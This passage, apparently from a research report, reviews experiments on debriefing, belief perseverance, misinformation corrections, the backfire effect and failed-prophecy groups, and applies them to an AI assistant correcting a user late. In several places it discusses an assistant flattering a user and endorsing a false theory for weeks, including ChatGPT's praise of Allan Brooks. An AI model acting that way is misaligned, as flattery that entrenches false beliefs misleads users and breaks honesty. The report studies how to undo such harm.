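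Greene and colleagues describe an earlier study by Oeberst and colleagues in which the first correction was less direct. After three sessions of heavy suggestion by interviewers, 56% of participants reported a false memory. The interviewers then reminded them that apparent memories can come from photographs or family stories, and explained how memory reconstructs the past. They thereby withdrew the support for the memory without telling participants that the event never happened. The share with a false memory fell to 23%, but about 60% still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, after a full debriefing, about 25% still accepted or remembered it.

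The two studies used different events and different amounts of pressure, and some of the supposedly false events in the earlier one may have happened. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if withdrawing the basis of a belief affects it differently from contradicting it.

### Beliefs that fit what people already think

In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) showed readers of an Irish news site invented stories about COVID-19, such as one claiming that coffee protected against severe symptoms. They then debriefed the readers by showing them each invented story again, saying that it was false and adding a true statement on the same subject. They contacted participants a week later and analysed 1,547 replies.

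Average belief in the invented stories had been 29 on a scale from 0 to 100. After a week it was 19 for the stories participants had seen before and 22 for new invented stories. People therefore believed a retracted story slightly less than one they had never seen, which is about the strongest evidence of dislodging this design could provide. The researchers debriefed every group because they did not want to leave people misinformed during a pandemic. An earlier study by the same group had found that the benefit was still present after six months.

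Belief persisted most in the story that programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, the firm known for misusing Facebook data. At the end of the follow-up, just after another debriefing, 22% of participants still said they believed it, compared with 5% to 7% for the other three stories. More people had believed this story at the outset than any of the others, perhaps because it matched worries they already had about the app.

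The weakness of debriefing shows more clearly with political beliefs. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) repeated two well-known misinformation studies with 1,827 Americans and varied whether a standard debriefing came before or after the questions. Among people questioned before the debriefing, false claims about COVID-19 vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people debriefed first, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among those who had seen no false claims. The 5.9-point difference could have been due to chance. The standard debriefing worked more consistently on harmless myths, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

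The researchers then designed a stronger debriefing. It came as soon as possible after the false claim, included a detailed fact-check, and made participants tick a box to confirm that they had seen false information for research. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, it improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

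Those effects are large, but the box makes them harder to interpret. Someone who has just affirmed that a claim is false may feel obliged to answer the next question consistently, whatever they privately think. Clayton and colleagues say future work should check whether the change is sincere and whether it lasts. They also tested only the whole package, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the fact-check, the part an assistant could most easily copy.

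### Feelings that outlast the correction

People can accept that negative feedback was false and still feel worse because of it. Miketta ran five experiments that threatened participants' self-esteem with standard methods, mostly false negative feedback, and then tried to undo the harm with written debriefings, spoken debriefings and an exercise in which participants affirmed their own worth. None of these worked reliably, and some effects lasted a day or longer.

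Two more experiments used a virtual ball game in which the other players, who did not exist, stopped throwing the ball to the participant. Miketta tried the kind of debriefing that McFarland and colleagues had found effective. It did not significantly improve participants' mood, and the after-effects lasted for several hours.

These experiments measured mood, self-esteem and similar reactions, so they don't contradict the studies in which false beliefs disappeared. They do suggest that a user's feelings need not change with the user's beliefs. Miketta describes one school of thought on which feelings also help sustain beliefs. On this view, someone who felt brilliant for an evening really did feel that way, and no later message can change that. After false praise, the lingering feeling would be pleasant, at least until the user takes in what the correction implies. Miketta's participants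 had mostly received criticism or rejection, so the thesis doesn't show how long the good feeling from false praise would last.

### How firm the 1975 result is

Nobody appears to have published a large, preregistered, direct replication of the suicide-note experiments. This matters because the 1975 experiments divided 204 young women among several conditions, and many famous social psychology findings from that period shrank or vanished when others repeated the studies.

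There is considerable indirect evidence that beliefs persist after their basis is withdrawn. Anderson and colleagues mention experiments in which false impressions of people's persuasiveness and logical reasoning survived in the same way. McFarland and colleagues reproduced this persistence after a standard debriefing, then showed how to remove it. Miketta, reviewing the field four decades later, called perseverance very robust but its causes poorly understood. Vague debriefings have also failed in modern studies with samples of hundreds or thousands.

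In nearly all of these experiments, a specific and complete correction removed most of the false belief, and in none did it make the average participant believe more firmly. When a correction failed, it typically weakened the belief too little rather than strengthening it. There is less support for the impression, left by many textbook accounts, that people cling to their beliefs whatever anyone says.

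### From the experimenter to the assistant

Praise from an assistant works much like a score of 24 out of 25. In both cases, a source that seems knowledgeable tells people they are good at something they can't easily judge for themselves. But the participants who judged suicide notes received one score in a single session, while Allan Brooks received praise from ChatGPT for about three weeks.

Chatbot users also explain their beliefs, as the firefighter students did, but without being asked. Someone with a theory about numbers explains it to the assistant, answers the assistant's questions, finds applications and responds to objections. If writing a single page of explanation can preserve most of a belief after its evidence is withdrawn, a conversation of several hundred messages probably produces many more reasons that a correction would have to address. The assistant will have written many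 of these reasons too, and if it takes back only its compliments, it leaves them unanswered. No experiment has measured whether people hold on to reasons that a chatbot wrote for them as firmly as to those they wrote themselves.

The experimenter's authority is the hardest feature to carry over to an AI assistant. An experimenter who debriefs a participant has a respectable reason for having lied, knows exactly which statements were false, and could produce the list of random scores to prove it. Even so, the experimenter has just admitted to lying, and Greenspan and Loftus note that participants may suspect that the debriefing is another deception. Costello and colleagues kept the experimenter's authority in their AI experiments, because the researchers made the admission.

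Unlike the experimenter, an assistant that corrects itself in the middle of a chat can't show the user a record of why it agreed. Its statement that it was only being agreeable comes from the same system that the user now has reason to doubt. Timing can make this worse, because users often prompt a correction by expressing doubts, as Brooks did when he brought Gemini's verdict back to ChatGPT. An assistant that always agrees would also agree with the doubts, so a user who fully accepts the withdrawal has reason to wonder whether it is more flattery. The experimenter's participants didn't have this problem. The assistant can avoid it by pointing to an error that the user can check, like a division by zero in a proof.

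## Experiments on correcting false claims, and the search for backfire

Debriefings at worst did too little, but for a while corrections of political claims had a reputation for doing harm. After 2010, many journalists and science bloggers reported that correcting a false belief tends to strengthen it. Psychologists call this strengthening a backfire effect. A late correction that backfired would entrench the belief.

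### The experiment on Iraq's weapons

The idea that corrections can backfire comes mainly from two experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. They studied the false claim that weapons of mass destruction were found in Iraq during the 2003 invasion. Some participants received a correction, and all rated the claim on a five-point scale. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer report in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) that liberals accepted the correction, but conservatives who received it believed the claim more than conservatives who did not.

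The result weakened within the same paper. Nyhan and Reifler ran the first experiment in 2005. When they tested the claim again in 2006, the correction lowered conservatives' belief, according to *Processing political misinformation* (2017). It backfired only among conservatives who rated Iraq as the most important problem facing the country. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that backfire may require a strong belief that is part of someone's political identity. A user who has come to see himself as the discoverer of a new branch of mathematics would fit that description, except that the identity isn't political.

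Later reports of backfire also came from subgroups. Researchers found it for vaccines among people who already disliked them, for climate change among Republicans, and for the rumour about "death panels" among Sarah Palin's politically knowledgeable supporters. The type of subgroup varied, and the outcome was sometimes belief and sometimes what people intended to do. A researcher who checks twenty subgroups at the usual statistical threshold should expect about one false alarm.

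In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. None of the corrections backfired, even on the polarised issues where theory predicted they would. Haglin (2017) repeated one of Nyhan and Reifler's vaccine experiments with identical methods and also found no backfire.

Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter in a 2019 study that also failed to find the effect. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, on his website, Nyhan (2024) refers readers to his article "Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions". Judging by the title, he still thinks misperceptions last but no longer attributes this to backfire.

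### How an unreliable question can imitate backfire

Some reported backfires may never have happened, because people often give different answers to the same question on two occasions even if nobody has tried to change their minds in between. Researchers measure a question's reliability by the correlation between the two sets of answers, where 1 means the first set predicts the second perfectly.

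Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to move toward the average when people are asked again, can make a correction seem to backfire even when it lowers everyone's belief. Suppose people rate a claim at 5 out of 10 on average, and a correction takes 1.5 points off everyone's rating. Some people answered 1 the first time, partly by chance. If they were asked again without a correction, they would average about 1.6 on a question with a reliability of 0.85, and about 3.4 on one with a reliability of 0.40. The correction lowers those averages to 0.1 and 1.9. On the less reliable question, the group's average still rises from 1 to 1.9, which looks like a backfire.

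Swire-Thompson and colleagues found signs of this problem in the published studies. Of the backfires they counted, 81% came from single-question measures, which are usually less reliable than measures with several questions. Backfire occurred with 37% of single-question measures and only 8% of the others.

Two years later, *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested the explanation directly in experiments with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims, for example that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. About half the participants then read a correction of each claim, with a short explanation and a reputable source. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

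For the average claim in the first experiment, 12.65% of people who had read a correction raised their rating by at least two points out of ten, compared with 24.03% of people who had received no correction. The second experiment gave a similar result. In both experiments, belief in every claim rose at least as often without a correction as with one, so the increases alone don't show that the corrections backfired.

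Claims with less reliable ratings had more apparent backfires. Reliability accounted for 37% of the differences between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Claims that people considered important, or believed strongly beforehand, were no more likely to backfire. That counts against Nyhan and Reifler's suggestion, though the beliefs tested, such as one about Marmite, were probably central to few participants' lives.

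The same caution applies to chat logs. A user who sounds more certain a week after a correction might have become more certain without it. Regression to the mean, however, would usually make a late correction look more effective than it was. If an assistant has brought a user's certainty to 95 out of 100 and the question measures certainty unreliably, chance variation tends to make the next answer lower. The scale also leaves almost no room to show entrenchment.

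### Does denying a claim make it more believable?

Memory could also cause backfire. People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A correction usually has to repeat the claim it denies. If readers later remember the claim but forget the denial, the correction might strengthen their belief in the claim.

The most cited evidence that corrections backfire is an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. People who read the flyer had less favourable attitudes toward vaccination than people who never saw it. Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce such results. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), researchers repeated an earlier vaccine experiment with more questions per outcome and found no backfire. The first experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation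 to new audiences?* (2020) produced a backfire after a week, but the same researchers could not reproduce it in two follow-ups.

If anything, repeating a false claim when correcting it seems to help. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite several studies in which people changed their beliefs more when the false claim appeared immediately before its correction, perhaps because they noticed that the two conflicted. An assistant therefore has little reason to avoid repeating its error when correcting it.

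The illusory truth effect is well established when there is no correction. In one 2018 study, seeing a fake headline once beforehand raised belief in it by about as much as a "disputed" tag lowered it. If an assistant has endorsed a theory two hundred times, a single correction has more to overcome than it would after one exposure, even if each repetition adds less to belief than the one before.

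### Corrections that look self-serving

The best recent evidence for backfire involves corrections that people have reason to distrust. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, with 1,156 people in total, on how people respond to a denial of something they had never heard alleged. In one invented news report, a football club's chairman says that a star player's absence is not due to a failed drug test, though some readers had seen no earlier mention of drugs.

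In the first experiment, such denials did not make readers rely more on the denied cause. The second tested half the participants after a week and again found no backfire. For the third, the researchers chose two reports with denials that people in a pilot study had found hard to believe. One report contained the drug-test denial, and in the other a city spokesperson said that a new stadium had not caused a budget deficit.

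This time, readers who saw the denials were more likely to mention the denied cause in their written answers. One reader took the officials' denial as a sign that the new stadium probably was to blame. The same readers' responses on rating scales showed no backfire, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about nine to one.

The written answers may have been misleading, because readers who have never heard of a drug test almost never mention one, so any reference to drugs can only raise the score. The researchers also compared different stories instead of varying whether readers trusted the same denial. The result is therefore only weak evidence that distrust might cause backfire.

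Prike and colleagues add that backfire can be fully rational when a source is unreliable or stands to gain from the denial. A user who expects the authorities to suppress a real discovery reasons in a similar way. A correction from an assistant could also look self-serving if the user thinks the company is trying to avoid a lawsuit. But these participants had no prior belief, so the experiments show at most how a denial can create a belief. They didn't test whether a denial can strengthen a belief someone has held for weeks.

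### What a successful correction leaves behind

More often, people accept a correction but keep using the claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. It resembles belief perseverance, but experiments on it usually concern beliefs about the cause of an invented event rather than about a participant's own ability.

Many of these experiments use a story about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told the story to 365 Americans in 12 short messages styled as breaking news on Twitter. An early message suggested that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had caused the fire. A later one said there were none. Participants then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who wrote "gas cylinders" were still using the corrected claim.

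People who received a correction referred to the paint and gas about a third as often as people who received none. Yet 27% of those who read a plain correction still used the claim in at least one answer, even though they could recall the correction.

A second experiment, with 158 people, added an identically structured story about a van crash, which falsely claimed that the driver had been drinking. After a plain correction, 65% of those who read about the fire remembered the correction but still used the false claim, compared with 22% of those who read about the crash. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the story. The researchers had no group that never heard the claim, so some people might have guessed that flammable materials were involved without being told, although the scoring made this unlikely.

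Something similar could happen after a late correction. A user might agree that his theory of numbers is wrong, then a week later advise a friend against online banking because he thinks encryption isn't safe. Asking him whether he still believes the theory would miss this.

### Why people keep using the claim

The first of two main explanations is that readers build a mental model of the event in which each part explains another. The correction removes the cause of the fire and leaves a gap in the model, and people prefer a discredited cause to none. Corrections work better when they supply another cause, which supports this explanation, though often they still don't work completely.

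According to the second explanation, people remember both the claim and the correction but don't always retrieve both. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. This would explain why more familiar claims have more influence after a correction. The two explanations can both be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is a gap in the person's mental model, an assistant should give a correct explanation for what the false claim had seemed to explain. If the problem is retrieval, the assistant should repeat the correction and make it easy to remember.

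Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the first explanation with 435 people. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter said a pharmaceutical company had illegally dumped chemicals. Another later said there was no evidence of this and that the factory had complied with all standards. The researchers described each reporter either as a journalist with a record of accuracy or as a blogger with a record of misleading people.

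Half the participants read these descriptions before each reporter's statement. The other half read them only after the statements and nine questions about how they understood the situation. All participants then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating claims, including one that the company should take responsibility.

When the descriptions came first, participants relied more on the accusation after the correction if the accuser was described as credible, and less if the corrector was. Descriptions that came afterwards had no effect, even though participants received them well before the final test. If continued influence depended only on what people retrieve at the end, the late descriptions should have had some effect. Participants' understanding of the event just after the correction also predicted how much they relied on the accusation later.

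The evidence favours the mental-model explanation but isn't conclusive. Hey and colleagues acknowledge that people may have forgotten the late descriptions. For people who read the descriptions first, the original understanding also continued to influence their answers, separately from the updated one, as if the correction had added a second version without deleting the first. The experiment used only one story.

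The timing result is discouraging for late correction. An assistant that says "I was only being agreeable" is telling the user how reliable a source was after the user has built on what it said. Participants also treated an accuser they knew nothing about much like one they knew to be credible. However, the late descriptions in this experiment did not mention the accusation again, and the researchers suggest repeating the claim when revealing that its source was poor, so that people connect the two. An assistant could say which of its earlier judgements it made without any basis, instead of only describing itself as agreeable.

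### Contradicting the claim and discrediting its source

Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, compared two kinds of correction that resemble contradicting and withdrawing. Each of 292 participants read five invented articles. In one, a researcher said that a blood-pressure drug also treated menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then said that the claim was false, that the researcher had not disclosed funding by the drug's manufacturer, both, or neither. In both kinds of correction, readers were told to disregard the claim.

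The researchers scored how much participants relied on the claim, from 0 to 10. Readers who never saw it scored 4.11, and readers who saw it unchallenged scored 6.87, which is 2.76 points higher. The last column uses the scale from the start of this report.

| What followed the false claim | Reliance on the claim | Share of the lift removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.87 | 0% |
| The source had a conflict of interest | 5.17 | 62% |
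| The claim was false | 4.62 | 82% |
| Both | 4.17 | 98% |

After the combined message, readers believed about what they would have if they had never seen the claim, which is rare in this field. The contradiction had more effect than the attack on the source. This is consistent with the odds calculation, where withdrawing works better than contradicting only after repeated agreement, because here the source had spoken once, immediately before the correction.

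In a second experiment with 564 people, learning that a person had a record of making false claims also lowered readers' average belief in that person's new claims, from 5.86 to 4.10. The gynaecologist was discrediting someone else, but an assistant that discredits its own earlier praise may likewise lower the user's trust in whatever it says next, including the rest of the correction.

### Does it help to explain how the error arose?

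The warehouse experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers mainly tested whether a correction works better when it explains why the false claim was made. They compared a plain correction with one that blamed the claim on an honest mistake and one that blamed it on a lie. Neither explanation worked better than the plain correction. In the first experiment, 23% of people who read about a mistake and 28% of those who read about a lie still used the claim while remembering the correction, compared with 27% of those who read the plain version. The explanations showed no advantage in the van-crash story either.

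This seems to disagree with Ecker and colleagues, who found that a correction worked better when it added a reason to distrust the source. But that improvement was small, from 4.62 to 4.17, and each of their participants read every version. Connor Desai and Reimers gave each participant one version, with around 90 people per group. Their results are compatible with the lie explanation reducing references to the claim by about a third or increasing them by roughly half, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

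The reason given for the error might matter too. In an earlier study by Barnes and colleagues, accusing a scientist of dishonesty or a conflict of interest reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as disputing the claims did, while calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. If this applies to AI assistants, an assistant that says "I was telling you what you wanted to hear" should reduce belief in its earlier claim more than one that says "I made a mistake".

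Connor Desai and Reimers point out that blaming a false claim on a lie might convince people that the claim was false but also make them suspicious of the person correcting it. That suspicion would be easier to justify when an assistant is correcting itself. Explaining how the error arose may still be worthwhile, since the user is owed an explanation, but the evidence doesn't support using it in place of a plain statement that the belief is wrong.

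### Self-correction, repetition and delay

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, a small effect of the false claim remained after correction. The correlation was 0.05 in size, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's answers, and was only just statistically significant.

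They also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, were coherent, and fitted the audience's worldview. Corrections worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times before the correction, and when time had passed between the claim and the correction.

These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one thing at a time. The comparisons showed an advantage for self-correction, but Sen and Lee's chatbot experiment found no such advantage for belief. In *Processing political misinformation*, the identity of the corrector also mattered less than the researchers had expected.

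An assistant also may not get the full benefit of admitting an error. A person who admits one usually suffers some embarrassment or loss of reputation, which makes the admission more believable. An assistant loses very little, and many users have seen one apologise for an answer that was right. If users have noticed this, they may give its admissions less weight than a person's.

The evidence on delay is mixed. Ecker and colleagues cite experiments in which continued influence appeared whatever the interval between claim and correction. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, because the effect could occur at every interval and still be larger at long ones, but it suggests that correcting quickly isn't enough to prevent continued influence. In the false-memory study by Greene and colleagues, a clear debriefing removed most of a belief that had developed over weeks.

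The effect of a correction can fade with time. In the second experiment by Prike and colleagues, correcting a claim that people had already read had less than half the standardised effect after a week that it had immediately. The correction still helped, and it hadn't backfired. In the Marmite experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, detailed corrections still had a large effect after three weeks. Results measured immediately after a correction may therefore overstate its effect a month later.

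Delay and repetition are hard to separate in a long chat, because an assistant that waits another week to correct a user has usually agreed with them many more times by then. The experiments seem to give stronger evidence that repetition is a problem than that delay is.

### A dispute over how much corrections achieve

A second meta-analysis seems to support a much more pessimistic conclusion. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín combined 205 estimates from studies of scientific misinformation, with 60,861 participants, and concluded that attempts to debunk it were unsuccessful on average. Their overall estimate of the effect was 0.19 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

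Butler and colleagues (2025) objected that this figure combines two different effects. The correction effect compares people who heard a false claim and then a correction with people who heard only the claim. The persistence effect compares corrected people with people who never heard the claim. Chan and Albarracín had reversed the sign of the persistence effect and averaged it with the correction effect.

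If a correction brings the user who went from 50 to 80 back down to 65, the correction effect is 15 points and the persistence effect is also 15. Reversing the sign of the persistence effect and averaging the two gives zero. A zero on this measure therefore means that the correction removed half the lift, though most readers would take it to mean that the correction had no effect.

Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooled measure in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues. They define debunking as removing a misconception, so merely reducing it doesn't count as success. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, and pooling let them use the rest. They also found signs that researchers studying corrections tend not to publish failures, while researchers studying persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted. Combining the two literatures made the overall pattern look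 less biased.

Both sides agree that corrections lower belief. Chan and Albarracin put the correction effect alone at 0.39 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50, and say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found a much larger effect, between 1.14 and 1.33. The estimate clearly depends heavily on which studies are included, so none of these averages should be used to predict how a correction will affect a particular user.

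Butler and colleagues are right that the pooled figure is easy to misread. Of 52 later papers, they counted 18 that cited it as evidence that corrections are ineffective, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. For late correction, it is more useful to consider the two effects separately. The correction effect measures whether the assistant's correction changed the user's belief, and the persistence effect measures how far that belief remained from where it started.

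### What these conditions predict for an assistant

A user who has spent weeks with an agreeable assistant is in a poor position to benefit from a correction. They have heard the claim many times from a source they trusted, and have probably used it to explain other things. The correction also threatens the user's flattering view of themselves. It helps that the assistant is correcting its own error and can say exactly what it got wrong.

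A late correction will most likely reduce the user's belief, but probably not to its level before the assistant began to agree, and some of the drop may reverse over the following weeks. No experiment has combined all these conditions at anything like the strength of a three-week chat, so this prediction is extrapolated from experiments with one or a few exposures in a single session.

Losing the user's trust could make the outcome much worse. In the experiment by Hey and colleagues, the credibility of the accuser and of the corrector had separate effects of about the same size. If the user trusts the assistant throughout, its initial support for the belief and its later correction are both strong. But if the user comes to suspect a filter, as in the odds example, the correction is weak while the earlier support remains strong.

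That user is also the most likely to become entrenched, if distrust can cause backfire. The evidence that it can is a single result, which appeared in written answers but not on rating scales. An assistant that withholds a correction to prevent backfire avoids a small, uncertain risk, but each time it agrees again, the eventual correction becomes harder.

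## Groups whose predictions failed

The idea that disproof can strengthen a belief is about half a century older than the experiment on Iraq's weapons. Its best-known source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group that expected a flood to devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and supposedly believed more firmly after no flood came. The researchers' own notes now suggest that the group broke up.

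### The flood and the Christmas message

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, believed that beings from space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They warned her of the flood and promised that flying saucers would collect her followers before it came. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

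On December 20 the followers gathered at Martin's house. She sent them outside several times to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning she announced that, according to a new message, the group had spread so much light that the flood was cancelled. The members had mostly refused interviews until then, but now they contacted the press to share this "Christmas message". Festinger and colleagues saw this as a new urge to recruit.

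They explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Laughead had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, so admitting that it was false would have meant that he had lost it for nothing. He couldn't get the job back by changing his mind or deny that Chicago hadn't flooded, but he could look for a reason why the prophecy had been right after all, and for other people who agreed. According to the theory, each convert relieves some of the discomfort, so disproof should make believers recruit harder.

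The researchers did not expect this of every believer. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When the Bombs Drop*, list the five conditions they set:

1. The believer is deeply convinced, and the belief affects what they do.
2. They have acted on it in ways they can't undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, undeniably.
5. Other people support the believer in the belief.

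Festinger and colleagues added the last condition because they thought a believer without any support could not withstand such a blow.

### What the researchers' notes contain

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the research notes, telephone logs and transcripts in a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. Kelly also read the UFO magazines of the time.

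*When Prophecy Fails* requires for its argument that the group recruited little before the failed date and a lot after it. Festinger and colleagues described a brief effort in August and September 1954, with two press releases and a few talks. They believed that none of the more than fifty recipients of the first release had published it. Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. In that first release, Laughead announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Since April, Martin had been reporting instructions from space to spread the news, and she promoted her beliefs to local schoolchildren until parents' groups objected.

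Festinger and colleagues also classified two similar visits differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. On December 18, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. They counted the first as part of a period of minimal recruiting and the second as an example of energetic recruiting.

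Kelly's weaker evidence includes Riecken's December 18 note that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". The saucers had already failed to arrive when first expected, so a defender of the book could reply that the disappointments had begun by then. That reply doesn't apply to the magazine letters or the messages from the spring.

Marsh Ray, an observer who arrived on Christmas Day, saw no recruiting and found that nobody wanted to lead. Kelly offers a simpler explanation for the group's sudden interest in the press. Members were busy before the date, removing metal from their clothes and practising a password for the saucers, and afterwards they wanted to give their side of the story to newspapers that had been mocking them. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, reached a similar view forty years earlier without the archive, noting that the group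 had also sought press attention before the date.

### Observers who encouraged the believers

Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night of December 20, Martin first produced a different message to explain the missing saucers. Riecken mocked it and left the house. Laughead followed, and Riecken, pretending to be losing his faith, asked him for help. Laughead replied with a long speech about everything he had given up, saying "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken took the speech as confirmation of Festinger's theory. He went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the Christmas message.

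Both the speech and the message were therefore responses to a man the group revered. He had first asked for reassurance and then given it. Without him, Martin might have stayed in despair that night or found another explanation on her own.

Other observers also strengthened the group's beliefs. Elizabeth Williams told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood, and she later faked messages from space for another member. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told her about the study and asked her to end her inquiry, and university officials had it dropped. Martin took the mysterious arrival of Williams and a second observer as independent confirmation of her prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group. Their support, like Gemini's first answer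 to Brooks, was not independent.

Kelly concludes that Festinger and colleagues knew their central claims were false. The notes are strong evidence that the researchers interfered with the group and hid it, but weaker evidence of what they believed, since people who have influenced a group can still persuade themselves that it behaved as they predicted.

### How far Martin recanted

In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra and gained new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. According to Kelly, none of the volumes describes the failed prediction or promotes the Christmas message.

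Martin had clearly retreated, but in these remarks she did not plainly admit that she was wrong. In the same magazine article, Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Melton calls this spiritualization, in which believers decide that the event did happen, but invisibly. He considers it the usual way for a group to save a prophecy. His 1985 article opens with a then-recent message from Martin that warned of winds, fires and raging floods. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted, and they went on to study alien messages in Latin America with Martin.

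Martin's later silence shows that she stopped promoting the prophecy, though she may still have believed parts of it in private. Kelly also accepts that members kept up the belief for several days, and that one was still writing to Martin in January to ask for messages. Outside pressure also helped scatter the group. In the 1956 account, Martin fled Chicago because she was at risk of being committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep custody of their children. Festinger and colleagues speculated that the movement might otherwise have grown. Kelly's evidence makes that look unlikely, but the group was not left alone long enough to test it.

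Festinger also changed his account of how many people had believed. The 1956 book lists 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, of whom only eight were heavily committed and eighteen could hardly count as members. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed the messages completely. Readers of the second book would have thought that firm belief was much more common in the group than the first book reported.

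### Whether the theory survives

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. He argued that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs despite the failed prediction, and that flaws in one study don't undermine cognitive dissonance theory as much as Kelly thinks. Kelly's paper contains an answer to the point about commitment. Festinger and colleagues never said that a failed date should make people give up Christianity or Judaism, only the claims of the sect that set the date. By the same standard, believing in flying saucers doesn't count as believing in Martin's flood.

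This dispute also affects how to judge a late correction. Suppose a user gives up his theory of numbers but still thinks that an AI recognised his genius. Under Kelly's standard the belief has ended, but under Gulyas's it has probably survived, so a researcher would have to ask about both beliefs. Gulyas also claims that the commitment deepened, which is harder to show than that it lasted. Martin and the Laugheads held broadly similar beliefs before they met, and nobody measured how strong those beliefs were before and after December 1954.

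Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, had already objected that scholars judged the 1956 study only by whether believers recruited. The objection is fair, since recruiting is only one way to reduce dissonance. But recruiting was the book's most surprising prediction, and people can accept the general idea of dissonance without expecting disproof to strengthen a belief. Gulyas is probably right that the general idea holds up against Kelly's criticism, but the most famous example of people doubling down holds up much less well.

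### Believers in fallout shelters

In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a Pentecostal group that had gone into fallout shelters to await a nuclear war. Of the 135 people who went in, 103 stayed underground for 42 days. They came out convinced that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world, but they made no effort to recruit. Kelly cites the study as one in which neither conviction nor recruiting followed the failure, but Melton and Balch et al. report that the conviction lasted and only the recruiting was missing. Balch et al. are wary of the finding because Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event rather than direct observation.

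Balch and colleagues observed a small Baha'i sect led by Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, who predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. The researchers joined the sect's activities about a month before that date with Jensen's permission, waited with believers in three shelters, and interviewed 41 of his followers over the following months. Roughly 150 people in four states had planned to take shelter. The group met all five of Festinger's conditions.

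When 5:55 passed, hardly anyone mentioned it. A large group from one shelter went out to a restaurant that evening and ate mostly in silence. Jensen moved the date to May 7 and then suggested May 22 or 23. By then, the researchers knew of nobody who believed him. He compared himself to Noah, who he said had also been wrong about his first date. Some members who had seemed convinced now insisted that they had always had doubts.

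About 80 people attended the last feast before the predicted war. Thirty-six came to the next one, on May 16, where Jensen urged them to hand out his books all over town, but no one took any. By late September attendance had fallen to 11.

These numbers overstate the loss of belief. After six months, Balch and colleagues could find only four people in Missoula who no longer accepted Jensen as the figure promised in scripture, although many admitted to occasional doubts. Outside Montana almost everyone had rejected him, but the researchers had only eight interviews from those groups. The sect survived the failure. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (1997), Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues returned to how its members coped.

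A user who stops talking about a theory after a correction could be like the Missoula believers who stopped coming to feasts. The theory would disappear from the chat logs, but the user might still believe it.

### Why some groups lasted

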